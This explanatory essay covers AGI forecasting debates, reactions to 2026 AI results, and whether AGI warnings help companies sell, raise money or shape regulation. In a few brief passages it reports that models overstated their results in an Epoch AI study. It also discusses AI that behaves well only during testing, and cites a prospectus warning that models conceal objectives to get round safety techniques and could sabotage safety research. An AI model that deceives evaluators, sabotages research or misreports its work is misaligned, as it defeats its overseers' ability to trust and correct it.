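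The bigger difficulty is that the survey asked about scaling, and a researcher can think that scaling won't produce AGI but still expect someone to find a method that will. Stuart Russell, who contributed to the report and has long warned about AI, is an example. TechSpot's *Most AI researchers doubt scaling current systems alone* quotes him criticising the vast investment in scaling. Salvaggio writes in the title that most researchers do not believe AGI is imminent, which goes further than the survey did. "Unlikely" can also mean one chance in five, which is more than enough for the preparedness view.

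The survey is evidence against the claim that experts agree AGI only requires bigger data centres. Respondents also preferred, by 77% to 23%, designing AI with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over pursuing AGI directly. That result shows what they want the field to do rather than what they expect to happen.

### Would the effects be slow?

Even a clear and reachable AGI might need little special preparation if its effects took decades to spread. The best-known case for expecting such a slow spread is the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so they predict very large effects that arrive gradually. The name has confused people. A forum post titled *Is "AI as Normal Technology" a misnomer* objects that Narayanan has described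 a foreseeable future in which chief executives could let AI make most of the big decisions about running a company.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing an AI method, building products that use it, and the time people take to change how they work. Electric generators had little effect on measured productivity for nearly forty years after Edison's first central power station. Factory owners gained little until they had redesigned their buildings around production lines and reorganised and retrained their workers.

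Where mistakes can do serious harm, caution slows the adoption of AI further. The medical software company Epic built a tool to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. The tool relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in the tests it was partly identifying patients whom doctors had already begun to treat.

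Many people can also use AI for only a small part of their work. One study found that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The study estimated the gain in labour productivity at 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. Both ends of that range imply that people got about a quarter more done in the hours when they used AI, which is a big improvement but adds little to the total because those hours are so few.

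The main reply came from the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and soon becomes superintelligent. The group says that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious users, while the boldest users determine how quickly AI is adopted. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and says this happened largely without hospitals' involvement. The figure is striking, but it doesn't show how often the doctors used ChatGPT or how much they relied on it.

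More importantly, *AI 2027* doesn't assume that AI must first spread through hospitals. In its scenario, the early gains happen inside AI companies, which face little regulation and adopt their own models immediately. If those companies automate their research, they could have a superintelligence before most other firms have finished a pilot project, and it could then help other industries overcome their obstacles to adoption. The history of factory electrification can't rule this out, because generators didn't design better generators.

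*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, finds that the data on adoption can support either side. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, which suggests that the barriers that slowed earlier technologies are lower for AI. AI has had no visible effect on the whole economy, which might mean that adoption is slow, or that firms are still going through the costly reorganisation that comes before the gains.

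The two groups also disagree about how fast AI can learn from the world. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a program can master chess in hours by playing against itself, whereas self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers had to collect experience on real roads without killing people. The AI Futures Project replies that a teenager learns to drive in a few months. It attributes the delay to the amount of data the AI needed, which it thinks could fall. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is convincing for drug trials or economic policy, where people have to wait to see the effects on others, but weaker for software and mathematics, where an AI can test its ideas in seconds.

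### Capability, power and uncertain risks

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep growing indefinitely but, like Mueller, they deny that growing capability must turn into power. They would limit each system's power with ordinary engineering, by giving it only the access it needs, monitoring it, and building in automatic stops. They also think companies would abandon a badly behaved system early. If a robot stole paperclips from the shop because it was told to fetch them quickly, its owner would shut it down long before anyone let it run a factory.

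That is a good answer to a system that is clumsy or too literal, but a system that behaves well only during testing would pass the tests. Narayanan and Kapoor call deception an engineering problem and note that developers can examine a model's internal workings, with help from other AI. The AI Futures Project thinks these defences suit AI of roughly human ability but would fail against far more capable systems. It compares the situation to a spy agency, which needs good computer security but also has to make sure its employees aren't working for the enemy.

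The two sides also disagree about probability. The simple rule for deciding when to prepare needs an estimate of the chance of catastrophe, and Narayanan and Kapoor say that nobody has a sound way to make one. Insurers can estimate the risk of car accidents by counting past ones, but there are no past AI takeovers to count, and forecasters' guesses often differ by a factor of ten or more. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk might be zero and that research could show whether it is.

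The AI Futures Project replies that forecasters disagree just as widely about nuclear war, a risk Narayanan and Kapoor don't call speculative. It also compares their attitude to that of some commentators in early 2020, who declined to worry about the coronavirus because predictions of a pandemic rested on unproven assumptions. The reply is right that great uncertainty is no reason to act as if the danger were zero. But Narayanan and Kapoor do support some action. They want to spend money on finding out whether the danger is real, and to avoid measures that would do harm if it isn't.

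In November 2025 the two groups published a joint essay in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed to use "strong AGI" for systems that can do virtually everything the best people can do, but faster and more cheaply. The *AI 2027* group accepted that AI would be a fairly normal technology until strong AGI arrived. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that if it were built and adopted within ten years, things "would not be normal at all". They mostly disagree about whether anyone can build such a system soon. Narayanan and Kapoor think building one would take long experience in the real world. The three contributors from *AI 2027* gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035, all later than their April dates.

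### What the results of 2026 changed

In the joint essay, both groups also expected that the world in early 2029 would look basically as it did in 2025, and that AI would not be able to discover new science independently.

Less than a year later AI was solving famous open problems in mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, as OpenAI announced in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026). In November AI settled the two big open problems in optimisation, as Sophie Huiberts described in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026). The forecast already looks too cautious. It was about science, though, and mathematicians don't need laboratories, so it could still come true for biology or physics.

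AI also got much better at paid work. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent scored 2.5% at the time. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported a score of 41.3%.

A third result points the other way. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent an AI training method as good as a recent human one that they hadn't seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models, which already knew about the human method, did better but still fell short of it.

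The mathematics weakens the argument from word prediction most. Hanna and Bender may still be right about how chatbots work, but "predicting words from other words" is no longer a useful guide to what AI can't do. Lindsay's estimate of approximately zero also looks much too confident, at least for any definition of AGI less demanding than his.

It is harder to say what the results mean for the AAAI survey. If the models of 2026 are scaled-up versions of the models of 2025, the results count against the view of the 76% of respondents who doubted that scaling would lead to AGI. If the models depend on new training methods, those respondents may have been right about scaling, but their answer would be little help in predicting how soon AGI might come.

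The results are mixed for Narayanan and Kapoor. They had argued, reasonably, that passing the bar exam is weak evidence of being able to practise law, and that the best test of AI is realistic work. The Remote Labor Index is much closer to realistic work than an exam is, and AI improved on it very quickly. But the best agent still failed on more than half the projects. A freelance project also comes with a written brief and ends on delivery, whereas an employee has to know things that nobody wrote down and answer for mistakes later. The index doesn't measure how quickly firms reorganise around AI, so the results leave their main argument, that diffusion is slow, largely unaffected.

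Epoch AI's finding gives them some support. The *AI 2027* scenario depends on AI automating AI research, and these models could not do one of the most creative parts of that research. The finding is compatible with Amodei's statement that AI does a growing share of the work, since writing code and running experiments is different from coming up with the idea. But this is only one test, and the newer models' results suggest the gap may be closing. In a passage that the Asterisk essay quotes, Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that they are more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement happens.

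None of this answers the conceptual objection, and in one way the results strengthen it. The models of 2026 can settle questions that mathematicians couldn't answer for decades, yet they fail at more than half of a set of freelance jobs. It isn't obvious what anyone would learn about such a system from being told whether it is "generally" intelligent.

### Preparing without the word AGI

Much of what people who believe in AGI want also makes sense to people who think it is a myth. For example, a government needs to know quickly if AI agents have broken into a hospital's computers, whether or not the agents are intelligent.

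LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* uses two incidents from 2026 to show the danger of under-reporting. One involved RubyGems, a service that distributes software, and the other was a breach of an Australian government health portal. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI argues that voluntary reports from companies have not been enough. He wants mandatory reporting, powers to investigate serious incidents, more visibility into how companies use AI internally, and a government ready to respond to the next incident.

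Narayanan and Kapoor's general approach is resilience, which means improving society's ability to limit harm and recover from shocks of any kind. They list "no regret" policies that would help whatever AI turns out to be, such as early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, more technical expertise in government and funding for research on risks. They also want stronger defences in the systems that attackers target. For example, email filters stop fraudulent messages whether a person or a machine wrote them, and controls on dangerous biological materials work whether a terrorist uses a chatbot or a textbook.

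The *AI 2027* team supports much of this. In the joint essay, both groups asked for independent audits of the most capable models and agreed that current AI must not have autonomous control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons. Both also want governments to watch for a company that is secretly using AI to make rapid gains in AI. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt this will happen, but watching for it takes few resources.

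The two views disagree about measures that limit who may build or obtain powerful AI, such as licences for developers or a ban on releasing models that anyone can download. If superintelligence is coming, it may be safer for only a few closely watched companies to have it, but if AI is a normal technology, the same rules concentrate power and leave everyone dependent on a few models with the same flaws. Narayanan and Kapoor would cautiously encourage competition and open models, though they admit this could make a superintelligence harder to control. They don't think a compromise would work, because a measure that protects people in one case can endanger them in the other.

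They returned to the subject in a new essay in May 2026. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), the Berkman Klein Center's notice of the essay, quotes them arguing that governments should get better at ordinary policymaking, which would help with other technologies too. Stephen Downes, who disagrees with the essay, summarises the measures it counts as extraordinary as those that tend to restrict people because of anticipated harms, limit the freedom of those not directly responsible, and bypass the normal processes of government.

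Amodei's embedded evaluators could pass this test fairly easily, since they mostly gather information. It would be harder for his proposed speed limits on AI research to pass, because they would restrict companies before the worst harm had happened. People who expect AI to spread slowly have little reason to accept such a limit, while those who expect an intelligence explosion will answer that waiting for demonstrated harm could mean acting too late.

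## Do AGI warnings help companies sell and raise money?

Critics who call AGI warnings a form of advertising often borrow the term "criti-hype" from Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech. Vinsel defined it as "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype", and he applied it to a different group, academics and journalists who criticise new technology. In his 2021 essay *You're Doing It Wrong*, he complained that many of them believed companies' boasts and merely objected to what was promised. For example, suppose a start-up promises that gene editing will let parents design their children, and a critic warns of a world full of designed children. The critic has believed the promise, and neither side has asked whether gene editing can do this.

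In *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*, Belshaw cites an example from the writer Cory Doctorow. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wants investors to think the company is extraordinarily good at making people buy things, so anyone who warns that Meta owns a "mind-control ray" is repeating his pitch.

Later writers often use "criti-hype" only for companies that warn about their own products. Vice's podcast with Vinsel, *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*, introduces predictions of technological ruin as what people tell you "when they're selling something". But the typical offender in the 2021 essay was too credulous and had nothing to sell. Under that older meaning, a campaigner who wants AI companies stopped can be guilty of criti-hype, and so can a union leader who warns that AI will soon take every job.

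In either sense, the word applies only if the technology's powers are exaggerated. Someone who repeats an accurate claim isn't spreading hype, so calling a warning criti-hype can't show that the warning is wrong.

### How a warning could sell

A warning that a product could end the world also implies that it is very powerful. Investors may want a share of something that powerful, and customers may expect it to do their work. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, jokes that an AI that can wipe out civilisation "can surely handle some work emails". Engineers may want to work on the most important technology in history, and journalists will write about it.

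Warnings help sell a product only if the danger comes from an ability that people want to buy. Newport, in *Dear AI Companies*, imagines Ford publishing a slick report on its fear that its pickup trucks might soon burst into flames. Newport finds the idea absurd and wants AI companies to stop doing the equivalent. The comparison is less damaging than it looks, because a truck that catches fire is just defective, while an AI that breaks into a bank's computers without permission has shown that it is good at computing. It has also shown that it may not do what its owner wants, and a customer who notices this may be less keen to give it access to the company accounts.

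Companies' advertising gives some idea of which message they think sells. Serazio studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes of entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency. The commercials show AI organising book clubs and helping with children's fan letters. Anthropic released at least one different kind of advert, a July 2026 commercial about asking the "hard questions" of AI. Landymore (2026) covered it under the title *New Anthropic Ad Implies AI Could Kill Us All*. So Anthropic was willing to pay to associate itself with the danger, perhaps to look like the responsible choice. Warnings may therefore sell a company's trustworthiness rather than its product's power. Amodei's claim that some recruits choose Anthropic for its safety practices fits this explanation.

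### AGI as a story for investors

The best-documented version of the charge concerns OpenAI's early years. *AI Generated Business* (Merchant, 2024), a report for the AI Now Institute, opens with a 2019 public interview in which a journalist asked Sam Altman how OpenAI planned to make money. Altman said that he had no idea, and that once OpenAI had built a generally intelligent system, OpenAI would ask it how to earn investors a return.

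Merchant argues that this was typical. OpenAI had not worked out a business model in advance, and instead pointed the public, its partners and its investors to the pursuit of AGI. In his account, this combination shaped its rise as the defining Silicon Valley start-up of the decade. One of his chapter titles, "Marketing AGI, Shipping Commercial AI", describes the gap between what the company talked about and what it sold.

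This is good evidence that the *promise* of AGI helped OpenAI raise money, at least while it had no revenue to show, but much weaker evidence that warnings did. An investor could hear that OpenAI might build a machine able to do most valuable work and that the machine might be dangerous, and invest only because of the first possibility. Merchant also describes the growth of Nvidia, which makes the chips used for AI. Its market value rose from $418 billion in 2022 to more than $3 trillion in 2024, though its chief executive, Jensen Huang, is known for criticising talk of AI doom. Nvidia may have gained from other people's warnings if they led anyone to order more chips, but it didn't need to issue its own.

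### The clause that put a price on AGI

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and became the company's preferred partner for selling its technology, but the contract covered only technology that fell short of AGI. OpenAI later explained that its board would decide when the company had reached AGI, and that Microsoft's licence would not extend to such a system. The definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter therefore determined which technology Microsoft could license. The stated purpose of this arrangement was to keep AGI under the control of a nonprofit board.

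The charter's economic definition of AGI leaves a lot open to dispute. The Information reported in December 2024 that the $100 billion profit test came from a 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft. The figure was roughly the most that OpenAI's earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled to receive in profits. OpenAI was losing billions of dollars a year at the time, so by this test AGI was a long way off, however capable its models were.

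In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft changed the terms so that an independent expert panel would have to confirm any announcement by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032 even if AGI came first, but OpenAI would stop sharing revenue with Microsoft once the panel confirmed it. Willison recounts that the clause was gone by 2026.

Critics can fairly use this history to show that money influenced what "AGI" meant. It doesn't show that talk of AGI attracted Microsoft's money, and in one respect it suggests the opposite. Microsoft would lose its rights once AGI arrived, so expecting AGI soon should have made the investment less attractive. The later terms made AGI harder to declare, then made a declaration matter less, as one would expect if Microsoft wanted the products and saw AGI as a risk to the contract.

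### The charge in autumn 2026

*The AI Giants' Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* (May 2026) observed that companies like Anthropic regularly warn about AI "and then rake in tens of billions of dollars". The charge became much more common in September, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning about extinction. Several critics replied within a month but disagreed about how calculating the companies were.

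In *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, Marx (2026) argues that stories of escaping AI agents and coming disaster "generate press and impress potential investors", and that the environmental harm the companies cause is a greater threat.

Richard Seymour, in his Jacobin article *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), doesn't doubt that the people issuing the warnings believe them. He thinks the danger serves as a reason to build AI, on the grounds that worse people will develop it if conscientious people don't. A company that reasons like this can present its work as supremely important and worth an enormous share of society's resources. Seymour also argues that the danger is imaginary. He writes that researchers say a model has a "goal" because this helps to predict its output, and then treat the goal as a real force inside the machine that can produce further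 goals. He needs some argument of this kind because, if the danger were real, the work might be as important as the companies say.

Serazio concedes more to the companies, allowing that the danger may be real. He writes that a warning can be "both alarmist and advertising", whether or not anyone intended it as advertising. He reasons from the size of the investment that if these are to be the most valuable companies in history, they have to be selling the most powerful technology in history, and that nothing sounds more powerful than a machine that could cause extinction.

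In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball focuses mostly on who gets to define the problem. He argues that technology companies have promoted a myth of their own genius so successfully that they now seem to believe it, and that journalists go along with this because they assume whoever makes AI must understand it best.

If Seymour, Serazio and Ball are right that the people giving the warnings may be sincere, exposing a cynical executive would prove little either way. Their version of the charge depends on whether the warnings bring in money.

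### What Anthropic told its investors

Serazio could point to obvious commercial timing, because Anthropic and OpenAI were both considering going public at valuations of around a trillion dollars. OpenAI has since put off its listing, probably until 2027, according to *Anthropic Is Pressing on With Thursday IPO, Despite a Spooked Market* (Barmann, 2026). Anthropic went ahead on 19 November 2026 and raised $81.3 billion, the most ever raised in an initial public offering, according to *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (CBS News, 2026). The shares sold for $83 and began trading at $111.50. They briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion before closing at just over $97. American share indexes hit seven-month lows that day, according to *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026).

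Before selling shares, an American company has to publish a prospectus describing its business and the risks to it. Anthropic's became public on 26 October. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, the prospectus warns that the company's technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and acknowledges that people inside Anthropic share this concern. It also warns that misaligned models could sabotage the company's research, including its safety research. It says the models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, for instance by concealing their objectives, so Anthropic may become worse at measuring their safety. It adds that the insurance industry as a whole may be unable to cover the damage from a catastrophe.

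The risk section is also very long. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, puts it at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing. But the quantum-computing company Quantinuum used 50,400, even though nobody expects quantum computers to cause human extinction. The length may mostly reflect how lawyers now write these documents. Shareholders can sue over a serious risk that a prospectus left out, so companies have a strong legal reason to list them all, and the warnings are poor evidence of a marketing plan.

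How Anthropic presented the danger is more informative. Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator who takes the risk of extinction very seriously, thinks it was far too mild. His close reading of the prospectus, *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), finds that it mentions existential risk only briefly, treats most alignment problems as routine and tries to make Anthropic sound like a normal company. He thinks it also plays down how much Anthropic would sacrifice for safety. Amodei has publicly put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, which is much more alarming than "could pose". If extinction warnings attracted investors, Anthropic would have had a reason to make them stronger in its prospectus.

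But Mowshowitz also makes a point that helps the critics. He reads recursive self-improvement as the core of Anthropic's business plan, and says that in its prospectus the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. In September, Amodei had given this same process as a reason to slow the whole industry down. An investor who believes his account of how fast it is moving hears a forecast of growth as well as a warning, and even a speaker who means only to warn can't easily separate the two.

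### How investors reacted

To show that warnings raise investment, a critic has to separate them from everything else that makes AI companies attractive. Economists often do this with an event study, which compares a share's movement after an announcement with the movement they would otherwise have expected:

abnormal return = R − (a + b × M)

Here *R* is the share's return on the day and *M* is the return of the whole market. The share's usual drift is *a*, and *b* is how strongly it follows the market, both estimated from its past behaviour. As an invented example, suppose a share has no drift and usually moves 1.5% for each 1% move in the market. If the market rises 2% and the share rises 7%, the market accounts for 3 percentage points of the share's rise. The other 4 are the abnormal return, which the announcement may explain if nothing else happened that day.

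A survey experiment could test whether warnings about catastrophe affect how much private investors, who provided most of the early money, are willing to invest. Researchers would show them the same business plan with and without such a warning and ask how much they would invest.

Two market reactions in 2026 give rougher evidence. On Saturday 12 September, Amodei published his call to slow AI development. On Monday SoftBank, one of OpenAI's largest investors, fell 10% in Tokyo, and chipmakers in Asia and Europe also fell, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *美科技领袖呼吁放缓AI开发，全球AI股普跌* (2026), which relayed a CNBC report. In New York, Nvidia fell more than 3%, while Meta, Microsoft and Google's parent Alphabet rose. Roytburg (2026), in *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here*, attributes the split to hardware spending. Nvidia needs other companies to keep buying, whereas some of its biggest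 customers might profit from buying less.

Investors evidently took the call seriously, but they didn't treat it as an advertisement for the industry. SoftBank's fall is particularly hard for the critics to explain, because its stake in OpenAI should have become more valuable if talk of danger makes AI look like a better investment. The evidence is limited, however, because investors were reacting to a proposed slowdown as well as to a danger, and a slowdown could reduce sales even if the danger impressed everyone. Anthropic also wasn't yet listed, so it had no public share price to check.

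On the morning of 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve safety and security. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares rose about 7% when the market opened. This is the critics' best single piece of market evidence, because the company became more valuable immediately after announcing a costly precaution.

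Other things could explain the rise. Over the weekend, unconfirmed rumours had spread that Anthropic had found a way to use AI to defeat encryption, which might have excited investors much more than a six-week delay. The announcement of the delay also proposed limits for the whole industry, which could protect a leading company from its competitors. An event study would also be unreliable, because Anthropic's shares had traded on only six previous days, far too few to estimate how they normally move with the market.

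Ordinary business news also changed what people thought Anthropic was worth. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, up 45% in three months, but people were disappointed. Mowshowitz reports that the company's estimated value on prediction markets fell by about 4%, and he thinks it would have fallen further if traders hadn't already known that its models had lost ground to rivals. At least in this case, sales and model quality affected Anthropic's valuation as they would any other software company's.

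### What warnings might lose a company

Defenders of the companies point out that most industries play down the dangers of their products. Tobacco companies spent decades denying that cigarettes caused cancer, and they would hardly have done so if danger helped to sell cigarettes. This counts against the idea that frightening people is a standard sales technique. But the comparison has the same limitation as Newport's truck, because lung cancer doesn't make a cigarette more impressive. An arms manufacturer might be a closer comparison, since its customers do want to hear how destructive its products are, though they also want to be sure that its missiles won't hit their own side.

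A better reply is that warnings can hurt the company that makes them. If a company says its product might cause a catastrophe and the product then does, the company will struggle to convince a court that nobody could have foreseen the harm. Warnings also give politicians a reason to impose rules, which harms the company unless the rules happen to favour it. And a company that talks about danger may have to turn down business to stay credible. Anthropic refused to let the U.S. government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the prospectus warns that the dispute could drive away other customers. The refusal would have been a strange choice for a company that treated safety purely as advertising, though it doesn't prove that every warning is sincere.

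The success of ChatGPT is also a simpler explanation for the growth of AI investment. Campaigners had been predicting disaster for years before Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, and neither their warnings nor the book set off an investment boom. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Microsoft announced a new investment in OpenAI, reportedly worth $10 billion, the following January, two months before the open letter calling for a pause and four months before the one-sentence statement on extinction. The open letter did come before hundreds of billions of dollars of investment, as Serazio notes, but ChatGPT had reached 100 million users before the letter was published.

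ChatGPT's success can't explain the money that OpenAI raised before it had a successful product, and Merchant's account is much stronger for that period. Current sales alone can't explain current spending either. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, which is nearly twelve years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. Somebody must believe that the company will become far larger, but they needn't believe in AGI. If revenue kept growing by 45% a quarter, it would reach about $74 billion a quarter within a year, and an investor could be betting on a few more years of rapid growth.

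Some investors probably believe in AGI, and the companies' talk about it probably helped persuade them. It is much harder to tell how much the *warnings* added. The market evidence is mixed. Companies do issue warnings and then raise money, but the same pattern would appear if investors ignored the talk of extinction and looked at revenue.

### Fear as a reason to start a company

The clearest case of a warning that raised money is the founding of OpenAI in 2015, before any of these companies had anything to sell. Seymour notes that fear of AI was part of the justification for founding it as a competitor to DeepMind, which Google had recently bought. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it tens of millions of dollars, used to say that climate change was bad but wouldn't kill everyone, whereas AI could make humanity extinct.

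In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The email stayed private until Musk sued OpenAI years later, so Altman wasn't trying to impress the public. But his project would need money, and Musk was very rich and feared AI. Musk's money was a donation to a nonprofit, so it doesn't show that fear attracts investors who want a return.

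Other companies have similar origins. DeepMind's founders met Peter Thiel, one of their first investors, through the Singularity Summit, a conference run by Eliezer Yudkowsky's institute. Amodei left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic in 2021, partly because he wanted to take safety more seriously. In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else, by getting people interested in it, helping DeepMind get funding and influencing the decision to start OpenAI.

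Altman was talking about one of his harshest critics and may have enjoyed saying it. Still, *AI's False Gods* (AI Now Institute, 2025) claims that the people most vocal about existential risk helped to speed up the industry, and his remark and the 2015 email support that claim better than a magazine article does. Each founder believed AGI was coming and trusted himself more than his rivals, which was enough to have this effect without anyone exaggerating.

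It is hard to say how much OpenAI sped up the race. Google's researchers had published the design behind modern language models in 2017, and someone would probably have built a popular chatbot without OpenAI. But Google, the company OpenAI's founders had worried about most, hurried out a competitor within months of ChatGPT's release, so OpenAI clearly sped up the race for a while.

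## Do AGI warnings help companies shape regulation?

A warning that brings in no money might still lead to a law that helps the company. Regulatory capture happens when regulation comes to serve the regulated firms instead of the public. In The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026), the conservative commentator Erick Erickson gives the example of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which for forty years decided which airlines could fly the main American routes and never approved a new major carrier. Firms can also capture a regulator by persuading it to do very little.

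In 1983, the economist Bruce Yandle, who had worked at the Federal Trade Commission, described how moral campaigners can help businesses shape regulation. Baptists in the American South wanted a ban on Sunday alcohol sales because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, liked the ban because it closed their legal competitors for a day. The two groups never had to meet, and politicians could please both while talking only about the Baptists' reasons.

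In the AI version, people who fear extinction are the Baptists and the big AI companies are the bootleggers. Yandle's model helps explain why a rule has its supporters, but it can't show that the rule is bad. A ban on Sunday liquor sales might enrich bootleggers and also reduce drunkenness. A critic of an AI law therefore has to look at what the law does.

### How a rule can help a firm that obeys it

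Suppose, with invented figures, that a safety law costs every AI developer $10 million a year in testing and paperwork. That is 0.02% of revenue for a firm with revenue of $50 billion. For a start-up with revenue of $100 million, it is 10%, which could easily be more than its profit. The large firm can recover this cost if the law keeps out even a small rival. If that rival would have taken 0.1% of the firm's sales, or $50 million, and the firm makes 20 cents of profit on each dollar, it keeps $10 million in profit that it would have lost.

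Now suppose the law applies only to firms with revenue above $500 million. The start-up pays nothing, while the large firm still pays $10 million and gets no protection from start-up competition. California and New York use this threshold in their AI safety laws.

A threshold doesn't remove every advantage large firms have. A firm whose revenue grows just past $500 million suddenly owes 2% of it, a hundred times the large firm's share, when it may be about to become a serious competitor. Large firms also compete with each other. If one of them already tests its models and publishes a safety plan, a law requiring this adds little to its costs but may add a lot to its rivals'. Anthropic often asks for laws that resemble its own practice, so it is more plausibly accused of seeking this advantage over rivals than of wanting to crush start-ups.

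Some rules also burden companies regardless of their size. A company that lets anyone download its models can't monitor how people use them or take them back. If a law required this, even a rich company might have to stop releasing models that way.

### What the companies asked for and what they did

On 16 May 2023, Sam Altman told a U.S. Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the development of AI above a certain capability level and be able to revoke those licences. He added that the rules shouldn't hold back small companies or open-source developers. People who suspect regulatory capture still cite this hearing more than any other.

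In Europe, however, OpenAI had lobbied for looser rules. In *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, Perrigo (2023) used European Commission documents to show that in 2022 the company had urged officials not to treat general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as "high risk" under the planned AI Act. High-risk systems would have faced much stricter requirements. Eight days after the Senate hearing, Altman said OpenAI might leave Europe if it couldn't comply with the law, though he soon took this back.

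These positions are compatible, since a person can want strict rules for extremely capable AI and light rules for GPT-3. But they were convenient, because OpenAI was selling GPT-3 and had not yet built anything that would obviously need a licence. In May 2025 Altman told another Senate hearing that requiring government approval before the release of powerful AI would be "disastrous" for America's lead. OpenAI's models were much more powerful by then, so if the 2023 request was a plan to win protection through licensing, the company dropped the plan just as licensing was becoming relevant.

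State legislation is a better test because companies had to respond to specific proposals. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to write safety plans and be able to shut a model down, and it would have let the state sue them over catastrophic harm. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it. Anthropic first asked for changes, including less enforcement before any harm had occurred. After legislators amended the bill, the company told Governor Gavin Newsom that the benefits probably outweighed the drawbacks. Newsom vetoed the bill that September, partly because he thought a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security.

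The next year California passed a milder law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Anthropic endorsed it three weeks before Newsom signed it. OpenAI asked him to treat companies as complying with state rules if they had accepted a comparable federal or European scheme. In December 2025, New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, after narrowing it. By then both OpenAI and Anthropic supported it, though they also asked for a federal law.

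So most of the industry fought the strongest of these bills, and the company that warns most about AGI helped to weaken it before giving it qualified support. This is some evidence of regulatory capture, but mostly of the kind that leaves companies with weak rules. It doesn't fit the claim that companies frighten lawmakers into passing strict rules that only the largest companies can afford to follow.

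### The push to override the states

Federal pre-emption means that a national law stops states from making or enforcing their own. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House for relief from state AI laws, arguing that these laws could help China catch up. In May the House of Representatives passed the ten-year freeze that Hanna and Bender blame partly on promises of AGI. Amodei publicly opposed the freeze. According to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*, he argued that ten years was far too long given the speed of AI progress, and asked for a national transparency standard instead. The Senate removed the freeze by 99 votes to 1 in July. That December Trump signed an executive order to curtail state AI laws anyway.

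Talk of AGI can therefore support opposite policies. State safety laws look like an obstacle if AGI is a prize that America must win before China does, and like a modest precaution if AGI might escape control. The promise of AGI helped the companies that wanted fewer rules more than the warnings did, and it probably also did more to bring in investment.

Anthropic hasn't opposed all pre-emption. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, its June 2026 proposal, calls for "surgical" pre-emption that leaves states free to regulate matters such as child safety and consumer protection. According to The Decoder, Anthropic would let Congress override state law only with a federal system at least as strict. A company that operates in every state would save money by following one set of rules, but this condition limits how much it could gain by weakening those rules.

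### What experts feared in 2024

For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 AI policy experts about regulatory capture in the United States. They asked which outcomes would count as capture, which companies were influencing policy, and how. The experts mainly feared that capture would leave the country with no AI regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that put too much weight on some goals.

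Agenda-setting, which means influencing which issues officials discuss, came up in 15 of the 17 expert interviews. Ordinary advocacy such as lobbying came up in 13, influence over academics in 10, and companies' control of information in 9. Officials' deference to high-status people in the industry and influence over the media each came up in 7.

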